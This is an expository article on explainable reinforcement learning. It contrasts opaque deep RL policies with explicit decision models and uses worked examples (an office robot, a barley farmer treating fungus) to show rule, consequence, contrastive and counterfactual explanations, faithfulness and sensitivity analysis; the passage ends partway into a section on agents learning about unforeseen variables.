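# Interpretable Decision Models and Deep Reinforcement Learning: Can Agents Explain Why They Chose an Action?

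## What a policy is, what a decision model is, and what counts as a reason for an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation it can observe. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or the value estimates from which the policy is derived. Such agents have beaten professional players at board games and video games. Their networks contain a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why an agent chose an action just by reading them.

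An older way to build an agent is to write down its decision problem. A *decision model* lists the actions the agent can take, their possible outcomes, and how likely and how valuable each outcome is. If the agent uses this model to choose, the expected results of every action are already available to help explain its choice. But a person or a learning procedure has to get the model right, and many real problems are too large to write down in full.

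Research on making learned behaviour understandable is called explainable reinforcement learning. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them.

### Where the question came from

Programs have been able to explain their conclusions for about fifty years. Expert systems, which applied hand-written if-then rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, could print the chain of rules that had led to a conclusion. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, trace this technique to Shortliffe and Buchanan in the mid-1970s. Around the same time, decision analysts, who help people with hard choices by setting out options, probabilities and payoffs, began to draw decision problems as graphs. Their reason for recommending an option was that it had the highest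 expected payoff, calculated from those probabilities and payoffs.

Expert systems lost ground because they cost too much to build and were too brittle for the real world, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the funding call that opened the US defence research agency's programme on the subject. Methods that learn their own internal representations worked better but were harder to explain.

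The problem became famous when AlphaGo, a DeepMind program trained partly by deep reinforcement learning, played its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to Dazeley and colleagues, the DeepMind researcher David Silver reportedly had no insight into the move until he went through the program's calculations.

DARPA published its call for proposals on explainable AI in August 2016. The programme's manager put AlphaGo on an early slide for prospective bidders (Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*), with questions a user might ask, such as "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" Reinforcement learning was one of the two test areas. Bidders were to train a simulated autonomous system, such as a drone, whose decisions an operator could review after the mission.

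The call also asserted an inherent tension between performance and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The chart illustrating this on Gunning's slides is labelled "notional", so it does not plot measured data. Research under the programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) credits the programme with starting the current interest in explaining reinforcement learning agents.

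### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical description of the agent's situation is the *Markov decision process*,

$$M = \langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The "Markov" assumption is that the present state contains everything that helps predict the next one, so earlier history can be ignored.

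In these terms a policy that always picks one definite action is a function from states to actions,

$$\pi : S \to A .$$

Its *value function* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s') .$$

The *action-value function* asks the same about taking some particular action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards:

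$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s') .$$

Many versions add a penalty for acting. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest value under that policy.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey that Boutilier, Dean and Hanks first published in 1999, gives the example of an office robot. In the simplest version, the robot can fetch and deliver mail and coffee. It receives a reward of 3 when there is no open coffee request, 1 when there is no undelivered mail, and 4 when there is neither. Mail deliveries always succeed. Coffee deliveries succeed three times in ten and otherwise change nothing.

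Suppose the robot holds both the mail and the coffee, somebody is waiting for each, and there is time for one more action. Without discounting, the action values are

$$Q(\text{deliver coffee}) = 0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.9, \qquad Q(\text{deliver mail}) = 1.0 \times 1 = 1.0 .$$

So the best action is to deliver the mail, although the coffee is worth three times as much.

The best action can depend on how much time is left. If the robot starts with empty hands and has two actions left, it should fetch the mail. With three left, it should fetch the coffee, because it has time to try delivering it twice, and that plan has an expected value of 2.43, compared with 2.0 for the mail.

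In a problem this small, a table can hold one number for each pair of state and action. Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, fills in such a table from experience. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent adjusts its old estimate a little:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment.

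No table is large enough for millions of states, or for states that are camera images, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the two main designs. A deep Q-network computes $Q(s,a;\theta)$ from its weights $\theta$, and training changes the weights to shrink the squared gap between the two sides of the update above. The policy is to take the action with the highest output. In a policy-gradient method, the network computes the action probabilities directly, and training shifts the weights toward higher expected return.

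Neither design needs the probabilities $P$. In reinforcement learning the agent usually does not know them and learns from samples of what happened. A Q-network is trained on the consequences of actions but outputs only one number per action, which limits how well its output can explain a choice. For the robot, a well-trained Q-network would output about 0.9 for coffee and 1.0 for mail. Nobody could tell from those numbers alone that the 0.9 stands for a three-in-ten chance of gaining 3 rather than a certain gain of 0.9.

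### Decision models as graphs

A decision model quickly becomes unmanageable when written out in full. A richer version of the office robot has six variables: its location, how tidy the lab is, whether mail is waiting, whether the robot has mail, whether there is a coffee request and whether the robot has coffee. Together they make 400 states, so the table of transition probabilities for one action has 160,000 entries.

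A *Bayesian network* avoids most of this. It is a graph with one node for each uncertain variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences the probabilities of another, with no cycles allowed. Each node has a table with the probability of its values, given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The probability of any complete combination of values is the product

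$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i) .$$

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes the robot's action of moving one room counterclockwise with 66 numbers instead of the 160,000. This reduction comes from the missing arrows. For example, there is no arrow from the robot's location to the tidiness of the lab, which means that the location does not directly affect how tidy the lab will be a moment later. A Markov decision process is called *factored* when its states consist of several variables, so that its probabilities can take this compact form.

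A *decision network* adds two kinds of node to a Bayesian network. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, and reward nodes say what the outcomes are worth. It is a close relative of the influence diagram that decision analysts use, in which an arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of that variable when it chooses. To pick an action, the agent computes for each candidate $a$, given what it has observed ($e$),

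$$EU(a \mid e) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a, e)\, U(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes and $U(o)$ is the reward for each. It then takes the action with the largest sum. Analysts have typically built such diagrams by hand for one problem at a time, though an agent can also learn a decision model, in part from what an expert tells it.

### Three things called a decision tree

The literature uses "decision tree" for three different objects, and confusing them makes claims about explanation hard to follow.

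The decision analyst's tree lays out a problem in order of time. Some of its forks are choices, others are chance events with probabilities, and the tips carry payoffs. For the robot with one action left, the tree starts with the choice between coffee and mail. The coffee branch then splits into success (probability 0.3, payoff 3) and failure (probability 0.7, payoff 0). Working back from the tips again gives expected payoffs of 0.9 for coffee and 1.0 for mail. These trees grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is one reason analysts began using graphs.

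In a *tree policy*, each fork tests the observed state and each leaf names an action. The tree contains no payoffs and usually no probabilities. One tree policy for the richer robot covers the case where somebody wants coffee and the robot has it. If the robot is in the office, it delivers the coffee. If it is in the mailroom, it picks up any mail before heading for the office. Anywhere else, it heads for the office.

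The third object, which we can call a storage tree, is a compact way to store the tables inside a decision model. *A New Perspective on Learning Context-Specific Independence* (2020) defines it for Bayesian networks as a tree whose forks test the parents of a variable and whose leaves each hold the probabilities for that variable. In the richer robot example, the plain table for how a delivery attempt affects the coffee request has 20 rows. A tree needs only three cases, because the location makes no difference unless the robot has coffee. Reward tables can be compressed in the same way.

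| Kind of tree | What the forks are | What a leaf holds | Example from the office robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's tree | Choices and chance events | A payoff | Deliver coffee, attempt fails: 0 |
| Tree policy | Tests on the observed state | An action | Coffee wanted and in hand, in the office: deliver it |
| Storage tree | Tests on the variables that influence some quantity | A probability or a reward | After a delivery attempt in the office with coffee in hand, an open request stays open with probability 0.05 |

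(The richer version of the robot is much better at carrying coffee than the simple one.)

### Two answers to "why did you do that?"

Go back to the simple robot, with both hands full and one action left, and ask why it delivered the mail.

The optimal choices for the last step fit into a tree policy with two tests. If the robot is holding undelivered mail, it delivers the mail. If not, but it is holding coffee that somebody has asked for, it delivers the coffee. Otherwise, the choice of action makes no difference. On this tree, the answer to the question is "because it was holding undelivered mail". This is a *rule explanation*, which identifies the features of the situation that triggered the action. It is correct, and anyone who knows the tree can predict what the robot will do.

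A *consequence explanation* compares the action's expected results with those of the alternatives. Here, the explanation would be that delivering the mail was certain to gain 1, whereas delivering the coffee had a 30% chance of gaining 3, an expected gain of 0.9.

The tree policy cannot supply this second answer. The best tree is the same for every probability of a successful coffee delivery above zero and below one third, so the tree does not determine the consequences. If a technician steadied the robot's arm so that half of its coffee deliveries succeeded, coffee would be worth 1.5 and the robot should switch to it. A person could work that out at once from the consequence explanation, but could not tell from the tree that the rule depended on a shaky arm. Somebody could attach expected outcomes to the leaves of a tree policy, but those outcomes would have to come from a model of the world,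 which the tree's tests and actions do not contain.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, make the same complaint about an earlier method that reported which features of a state tend to go with which action. It tells the user what the agent does, they argue, and not why. Their alternative starts from a question with two parts, such as why the agent goes up and then right (the fact) instead of right and then up (the foil). A transition model simulates both courses. A set of classifiers then translates the simulated states into terms a person can use, for example "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and the explanation lists what happens on one course and not on the other. All of this requires a transition model. Where the agent has none, they propose to train one separately.

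*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) contrasts an agent's best and second-best actions by subtracting what the agent has learned to expect after the second-best from what it has learned to expect after the best. With a deep Q-network driving a simulated taxi, the contrasts were noticeably fuzzier than with an agent that used a table, but they revealed a similar intention.

Both kinds of explanation can be about a single action or a whole policy. Saulières adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of actions. An operator who has just seen a strange move wants to know about that move, while someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs to know how it behaves in general. A tree policy serves both if it is small enough to read, because one path through the tree accounts for one action and the complete tree is the policy.

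In a pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people looked at sample explanations and tended to prefer those about the policy over those about a single action. The study was small, and the preference doesn't show which kind helps people understand the agent better.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation can be convincing even if it has nothing to do with what produced the action. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right or whether the explanation is faithful.

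Explanations need separate tests for usefulness, meaning whether they help people make better decisions, and faithfulness, meaning whether they accurately describe how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and their performance improves, even though every highlight misrepresents how the system reached its answer.

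They also think that explanations of complicated models probably can't be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so leaves something out. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

Explainable reinforcement learning takes two approaches. An agent may be *interpretable by design*, meaning that the policy it runs is readable, or a separate method may produce a *post-hoc explanation* after an opaque policy has been trained. Saulières's survey lists 54 papers on learning a readable policy directly and 34 on fitting a readable surrogate to imitate an opaque policy. Decision trees are the most common surrogates.

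A decision tree fitted to a neural network can be the policy itself or only an approximation of it. If engineers train a network, fit a tree to its behaviour and then let the tree control the robot, the tree is the policy, and a path through it is a faithful rule explanation. If the network stays in control and the tree is only used to explain its actions, the explanation describes the approximation and not the original policy, as Milani and colleagues point out. How good the explanation is then depends on how often the tree and the network agree, and they may well disagree in the unusual situations that lead people to ask for an explanation. Milani and colleagues worry even more about methods that learn from human examples to produce natural-sounding rationales, because these may raise people's trust in an agent without having any connection to how it decides.

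Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a model is called inherently interpretable, or interpretable by design, that claim needs verification like any other. Their example is attention, a component of neural networks that weights the parts of an input. Researchers had treated the weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that view.

Decision models can also be hard to interpret. DARPA's call listed probabilistic graphical models, which include Bayesian networks, among the more opaque techniques, alongside deep learning. A network with hundreds of variables is explicit, in that every number in it has a stated meaning, but it is not necessarily easy to read.

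Whether an action's consequences explain why the agent chose it depends on how the agent makes its choice. If it chooses by computing expected rewards from a decision network, the consequence explanation describes the comparison that determined the choice. But if a neural network picks the action and a separately trained transition model supplies the consequences, the explanation is post-hoc, and may correctly describe what the action would bring about while being wrong about why the agent took it.

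## How an explicit decision model yields a reason for an action

An agent that chooses by comparing expected rewards has already computed most of what a consequence explanation needs. It picked action $a$ over $b$ because the expected reward $EU$, summed over the possible outcomes, was larger for $a$. Subtracting one sum from the other shows where the advantage came from:

$$EU(a \mid e) - EU(b \mid e) = \sum_{s} \big[\Pr(s \mid a, e) - \Pr(s \mid b, e)\big]\, R(s),$$

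where $e$ is what the agent has observed, $s$ runs over the outcomes and $R(s)$ is the reward for each. An outcome that is equally likely under both actions drops out. What remains is a list of the outcomes that the choice affects, each with its payoff and the change in its probability. The answer to "why $a$ rather than $b$?" is in that list.

In *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, Klein (1987) calls a model of choice *explicit* if it represents the factors behind a choice, such as safety or cost, and combines them according to a theory of choice. A program that tries its options in a fixed order also makes choices, but it does not represent the reason for that order. Klein proposed a program that would justify choices from an explicit model and let users correct the model when a justification did not convince them.

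### A barley farmer in a hot season

The following example is constructed, and its numbers do not come from a real farm. A barley farmer has to decide in a hot season whether to treat the crop with fungicide. A healthy crop is worth 100, an infected one is worth 20, and treatment costs 10. Fungicide cuts the chance of infection from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected values are

$$EU(\text{treat}) = 0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 20 - 10 = 82,$$

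$$EU(\text{don't treat}) = 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 20 = 60 .$$

Treating is better by 22, and there are several correct ways to break up that 22. Going outcome by outcome, treatment gains 40 from healthy crops (0.4 more of them, at 100 each), loses 8 from infected crops (0.4 fewer, at 20 each) and loses 10 for the fungicide. The loss of 8 is confusing, because it makes fewer infections look like a drawback. It appears only because an infected crop still has some value. If the farmer counts instead what infection destroys, the same difference becomes

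$$22 = (0.5 - 0.1) \times (100 - 20) - 10 = 32 - 10 .$$

In an invited talk on models that add up weighted scores, Ouerdane (2026) argues that even a fully transparent model needs explanations that compare options. Anyone can reconstruct every step of the calculation, but a statement like "0.7 on price" means nothing by itself, because the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Differences between options are easier to interpret.

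For the farmer, the contrastive explanation is that fungicide costs 10 but saves 32 on average by lowering the chance of infection from 50% to 10%.

A *counterfactual* explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the choice to change. Suppose that treatment always removes four fifths of the risk, and write $p$ for the chance of infection without it. The gain from treating is then

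$$0.8\,p \times 80 - 10 = 64\,p - 10,$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds about 0.156. So if the untreated risk had been below about 16%, as it might be in a cool season, the farmer would have left the crop alone. The same method gives a threshold for every other number in the model, with the rest held fixed.

| Quantity | Value in the model | Treating stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection without treatment | 0.5 | below about 0.156 |
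| Cost of treatment | 10 | above 32 |
| Value of an infected crop | 20 | above 75 |
| Share of the risk that fungicide removes | 0.8 | below 0.25 |

A tree policy with the rule "treat in hot seasons" contains none of these thresholds.

### From a decision tree to an English sentence

The calculation is easy for two actions and two outcomes, but real models are larger, and the people who need the explanation may not want arithmetic. In *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988) wanted to bring decision analysis to practising physicians. They saw that computers had trouble explaining such advice without mathematics, although human analysts could give intuitive explanations from a decision tree.

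Langlotz and colleagues' program first compares the branches of the tree for two options. It looks for differences in structure (for example, a complication that only surgery can cause) and for matching variables that have different values on the two branches. It keeps the differences that account for the gap in expected utility, then selects an explanation technique and applies it to the most significant variables. This produces a symbolic expression, which the program translates into English without any formulas, probabilities or utilities.

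In the barley tree, both branches end in either a healthy or an infected crop, and each outcome has the same crop value on both branches. The branches differ only in the chance of infection and the cost of treatment. An explanation in this style would be that treating is better because it makes infection much less likely, which matters more than the cost.

That sentence is correct and easy to follow, but it leaves out the thresholds, so a farmer relying on it alone would not know when to stop treating. If the untreated risk were 0.1 instead of 0.5, fungicide would still make infection five times less likely, yet treating would lose 3.6 on average.

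The same word can stand for different probabilities. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013), first presented in 1990, notes that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean quite different things by "uncommon". The paper's prototype can print the phrase and the number together, as in "unlikely (p=0.1)". It also allows a different scale of phrases for different events, since an "unlikely" allergy and an "unlikely" death on the operating table may call for different numbers.

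### Asking "what if?" in Elvira

Several Spanish universities developed Elvira, a public software tool for building and running Bayesian networks and influence diagrams. In *Decision analysis with influence diagrams using Elvira's explanation facilities*, Luque and Díez demonstrate it on a small medical problem with a disease, a test and a treatment.

Elvira colours the arrows of the diagram to show the direction of each influence. The arrow from the disease to the test result is red because the disease makes a positive result more likely. The arrow from the disease to quality of life is blue because the effect is negative. The arrow from treatment to quality of life is purple because treatment helps patients who have the disease and harms those who do not. The colours helped model builders find probabilities that contradicted what the experts had told them about the direction of an influence.

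To answer questions about particular cases, Elvira converts the influence diagram into a Bayesian network. Each decision becomes a chance node, with the policy as its probability table. Each reward node becomes a chance node whose probability is the payoff rescaled to between 0 and 1. The user can then enter any finding and see how the probabilities and expected payoffs change. In the example, a positive test raises the probability of the disease to 0.70.

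This was not enough in one real case, when an expert helping the developers build a medical model wondered why it advised against a certain test. The obvious check was to enter a positive result and look at the probability of the disease, but Elvira could not do that because under the optimal policy nobody took the test. So the developers let users impose a policy for some decisions and have the program optimise the rest. With the test imposed, the probability of the disease stayed below the level at which treatment is worthwhile, even after a positive result. The model had advised against the test because the result could not change the treatment.

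Luque and Díez point out that "What if?" questions can be ambiguous. "What if this patient has the disease?" may be a question about what happens to such patients under the current strategy. In the example, they all get the test, and some may go untreated because the test misses the disease. It may also be a question about what the doctor should do if she knows from the start that the patient has the disease, in which case she should treat without testing.

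The barley example has the same ambiguity. If the crop would have stayed healthy without treatment but the farmer doesn't know this, the farmer still treats it and ends up with 90. A farmer who knew would save the cost of treatment and end up with 100. A counterfactual explanation has to make clear whether it changes only the facts or also what the decision maker knows.

### Explaining a choice whose payoff comes later

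Many decisions pay off only after further decisions. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, handle this by counting how often each state is likely to occur. If the agent starts in $s_0$ and follows policy $\pi$, the expected discounted number of visits to a state $s'$ is

$$\lambda(s') = \delta(s', s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s} \Pr(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, \lambda(s),$$

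where $\delta$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The value of the policy is then the number of visits multiplied by the reward for each visit, summed over all states:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda(s)\, R(s, \pi(s)).$$

In a factored problem, the reward is often the total of a few reward variables, each with a few possible values. The sum then needs only one term for each value of each reward variable, instead of one per state. One of the two test problems, which recommends university courses, has 117.4 million states but only four such terms.

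An explanation is *sufficient* if the terms it contains prove that the action is best. To check this, the program counts the included terms in full and assumes the lowest possible reward for everything left out. The total must still beat every alternative:

$$\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{i > k} \lambda_i r_i^{\min} > Q(s_0, b) \quad \text{for every other action } b .$$

The explanation is also *minimal* if no smaller set of terms satisfies the inequality. The program sorts the terms by how much each adds above its worst case and takes them from the top until the inequality holds. It then puts each term into a template sentence that states how often the action is likely to lead to some situation, and whether that is more often than with any other action.

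Khan and colleagues also tested the method on a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. The explanations are for the caregiver, who has to judge whether the system is working properly. In one example, the system should do nothing for now. The reasons are that this leads to clean, dry hands about 0.71 times, which is more than any other action, and to a step without a prompt about 12.71 times, which is as high as for any other action. (These are expected visit counts, so they can exceed 1.)

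Explanations were short in both problems. In course advising, one term was enough for 134 of 182 starting states, and two were enough for the other 48. In handwashing, where there were 19 possible terms, none of the 382 starting states needed more than six. Explanations generally needed more terms when the best two actions were close in value. In course advising, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best where one term was enough, and 81% as much where two were needed.

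The barley farmer example shows a weakness in the method. A healthy crop contributes $0.9 \times 100 = 90$. With the infected crops and the cost of treatment at their worst values, the total is 82, which is more than 60. The explanation therefore has only one term, that treating leads to a healthy crop about 0.9 times. This term is enough to prove that treating is best, but the reader never sees the cost, the 0.5 chance of a healthy crop without treatment, or the 60 that the proof needs for comparison.

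Students who tried the course adviser kept asking why one action was better than another, particularly when they preferred a different one. Khan and colleagues extended the program to fill in the same terms for the student's preferred action, so the student can compare the 0.5 with the 0.9.

### Explaining the probabilities

The farmer's explanation depends on a 50% risk of infection, which may itself need explaining. If that figure comes from a Bayesian network, the network can provide part of the explanation.

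One old technique is the *evidence weight*, which Henrion, Breese and Horvitz define in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* as the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Weights can be added when the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Some medical programs have used these weights to print a ledger of the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

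In the constructed example, suppose that one untreated field in five becomes infected across all seasons. The odds are then 1 to 4, or about −0.6 as a base-10 logarithm. Hot weather is four times as common for fields that become infected as for those that don't, which adds 0.6. The total is 0, which means even odds, and this gives the 50% risk. If the farmer had also planted a resistant variety that is ten times rarer among infected fields, the total would be −1. The risk would fall to about 9%, and treating would no longer pay.

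Henrion and Druzdzel looked for explanations closer to how people reason. They asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat. Then he notices small paw prints, which suggest a cat and make a cold less likely. When he hears a small dog barking, the dog accounts for the prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold more likely again.

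Some people traced the effect of each clue in this way, from one variable to the next. More often, people imagined a few complete stories, such as "Harry has a cold, there is no cat, and the dog left the prints", and compared how likely they were. The researchers designed one kind of explanation around each strategy. Comparing a few stories is quick and often gives nearly the exact answer, but the researchers warn that leaving out a likely story can severely bias the result.

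### Why ask, and when to stop asking

An agent can ask a question or run a test before it acts, and these are choices that may need explaining too. The *value of information* of a test $T$ is how much the agent can expect to gain by seeing the result $t$ before choosing:

$$VOI(T) = \sum_{t} \Pr(t)\, \max_{a} EU(a \mid t) \;-\; \max_{a} EU(a) .$$

The expected value of an answer is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer, and it is zero if no answer would change the agent's action. The agent's reason for asking is therefore that the answer might change its action and raise expected utility by enough to make up for the utility lost by asking.

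Suppose the farmer could buy a perfect forecast of whether the crop will become infected without treatment. Half the time it would predict no infection and save the farmer the 10 for fungicide, so it is worth 5. A test that is right 95% of the time, whether or not infection is coming, is worth 3.4. A test that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because it would move the risk to 70% or 30%, and treating pays in both cases. The medical test that puzzled Elvira's expert was worthless for a similar reason, but there the probability stayed below the threshold rather than above it.

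*A Representation of Uncertainty to Aid Insight into Decision Models* (Jimison, 2013) describes a decision aid that uses this idea throughout a medical consultation for patients with suspected angina, which is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The program starts with a model of the typical patient, in which each probability and utility has a distribution over a range of possible values. Answers to questions narrow these ranges. For example, a sedentary patient tends to mind occasional angina less than an active one does.

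The program ranks possible questions by weighing their expected value of information against the time and difficulty of asking them. Age and sex are already in the chart and take almost no effort to obtain, while asking the patient to choose between hypothetical gambles takes a lot. When the burden of the next question would outweigh its expected value, the program suggests stopping. This comparison depends on rough judgement, because somebody has to put a patient's effort on the same scale as the benefit of a better decision.

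A mechanic can use a related calculation to choose which part to test next. According to Henrion and colleagues, the cheapest way on average to find a fault in a motorcycle engine is to test the part with the lowest ratio of testing cost to probability of failure. In a simulation, following this rule had a lower expected cost than following the test sequences expert mechanics suggested, even though the rule used the mechanics' own estimates of costs and probabilities.

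### Sums that are too long to read

A correct sum can still be useless as an explanation. Pathfinder, a diagnostic system for lymph node disease that Henrion and colleagues describe, used more than 75,000 probabilities, and printing them would not help a pathologist. *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation* similarly objects that decision methods using rankings instead of numbers reduce the whole decision to one formula, so the user cannot see why one option beats another. The paper proposes constructing arguments for and against each option.

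Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, think that the calculations of Bayesian networks are harder to explain than those of programs that imitate human reasoning, because the networks follow a theory of how one ought to reason. Henrion and Druzdzel had already questioned this comparison in 1990. They saw surprisingly little evidence that rule-based programs described human reasoning any better than Bayesian networks did, and argued that a program that imitated people well would also copy their mistakes.

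The usual way to handle a long sum is to select what to include. Decision analysts have long used the slogan "insight, not numbers", and Henrion and colleagues give a practical test, which is whether a variable is likely to change the recommended decision, not merely whether it might be relevant.

Jimison's angina program applies this test to its display. It draws influential variables larger and hides those that would not change the decision. Its written explanations are meant for doctors who know the typical case, so they focus on how the patient differs from it. The program mentions a variable if its value is unusual, such as a very advanced age, or if a small difference from the typical case changes the choice between two treatments.

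Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, also select variables, for operators who must absorb a great deal of information during a power plant emergency. According to Khan and colleagues, an earlier version reported only the variable that the action affected most, among those that define the value. They object that one variable may not be enough to justify an action, and that the action's effects may extend beyond the next step.

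Sensitivity analysis helps with selection by varying the inputs and checking whether the decision changes. The barley farmer's table of thresholds is a simple example. Strat and Lowrance (1989), in *Explaining Evidential Analyses*, present an explanation tool based on the same idea for systems that handle uncertainty differently, using the theory of belief functions.

But varying one input at a time can miss combinations. The farmer should still treat if only the untreated risk changed to 0.3, or if only the cost changed to 20. If both changed, treating would lose 0.8 on average. A program that hides any input that cannot reverse the decision by itself would hide both of these, even though changing them together reverses it.

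### When the agent only approximates the sum

So far the agent has computed its expected values exactly, but this is not always possible. Henrion and colleagues cite a proof that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so we should not expect any exact method to be efficient for every network. Many large networks are still manageable. In 1991, a program could diagnose nerve and muscle disorders in under five seconds with a network of about 1,000 nodes. Another medical network of the time, with about 4,500 nodes and many intersecting loops, appeared intractable for exact methods.

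Approximate methods consider only some of the possible scenarios. Some methods draw scenarios at random, and others search for the most probable ones. Many can give an answer at any time, and the answer improves the longer they run.

The approximation matters more when the choice is close. Suppose the farmer's program estimates each infection risk from 100 simulated seasons with treatment and 100 without. If the untreated risk is 0.5, the program will almost never recommend the wrong action, but if it is 0.17, just above the threshold, the program will be wrong about four times in ten.

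A faithful explanation has to use the estimates the agent acted on, along with how uncertain they were. If a separate program later recomputes the sum exactly and explains the action from the exact numbers, that explanation is post-hoc. It could even show that the other action was better.

### A faithful reason can be false

Suppose the farmer's model is wrong and the untreated risk this season is 10%. The farmer treats the crop and explains that fungicide cuts a 50% risk to 10%. This explanation is faithful because that comparison produced the choice, but it misdescribes the field, where treating loses 3.6 on average. A decision model shows the agent's reasons, but whether those reasons are true depends on where the model came from.

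A decision model may contain a wrong number or a wrong assumption about cause and effect. Suppose an agent learns its probabilities from old farm records, and farmers mostly used fungicide on fields that were already at high risk. Treated fields may then show more infections than untreated ones. If the agent attributes this difference to the fungicide, it will advise against using it. Its explanation will be clear and will accurately reflect how it chose, but it will be wrong about what fungicide does.

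Explicit reasons make such mistakes easier to find. Lacave and Díez point out that a system can reach a correct answer through an incorrect argument, and that checking its explanations can expose the faulty step. Developers used Elvira's explanations in this way to debug HEPAR-II, a medical Bayesian network.

When the model and an expert disagree, the expert may be wrong. Henrion and colleagues report a real case similar to the barley example. Researchers built two systems for diagnosing and treating disorders in apple orchards. The rule-based system recommended fungicide whenever it suspected a fungal infection. The decision model weighed the orchardist's costs against the probabilities, and in one case it rated treatment as barely worthwhile, which went against the expert's intuition. After the analyst went through the discrepancy with him, the expert saw the problem differently and changed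 his mind. This is only one case, and his agreement doesn't prove that the model was right. But he and the analyst could argue about the model's costs and probabilities, which the rule did not contain.

Sensitivity analysis can show how wrong a number would have to be before the decision changes. The farmer can be unsure whether the untreated risk is 40% or 60% and still treat with confidence. Sensitivity analysis cannot test the effect of a variable that is missing from the model, because there is no number to vary. If a second disease thrives on treated barley and the farmer has never heard of it, every threshold in the table will be misleading. Innes and colleagues simulate a barley-growing agent that starts out unaware of some relevant variables and can learn about them from an expert.

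## Simulated agents that check an expert's advice against their own model

A farmer who has never heard of crop fungus has no opinion about how likely it is. This is an example of *unawareness*, in which a variable or an action is missing from the agent's model, so the agent has no estimate to update with new data. Most learning methods assume the agent starts with a complete list of possible states and actions, and they use data only to decide what is likely.

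*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) drops this assumption. In its motivating example, a barley farmer finds many of the crops deformed after several years of good harvests. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in high temperatures and that fungicide protects against it. The farmer now has to add fungus to the model and fungicide to the list of actions, work out what each affects, and revise what a harvest is worth. The farmer would probably never have discovered the fungus or the fungicide just by planting more barley. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends the method from single decisions to tasks with many steps.

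### What the agent starts with

The simulated farmer's model is a decision network. It starts with two actions (choosing a grain and using fertiliser), two facts the farmer can observe before acting (soil type and rainfall) and four outcomes, including yield and protein. The true problem also contains fungicide, pesticide, temperature, insects and several other variables.

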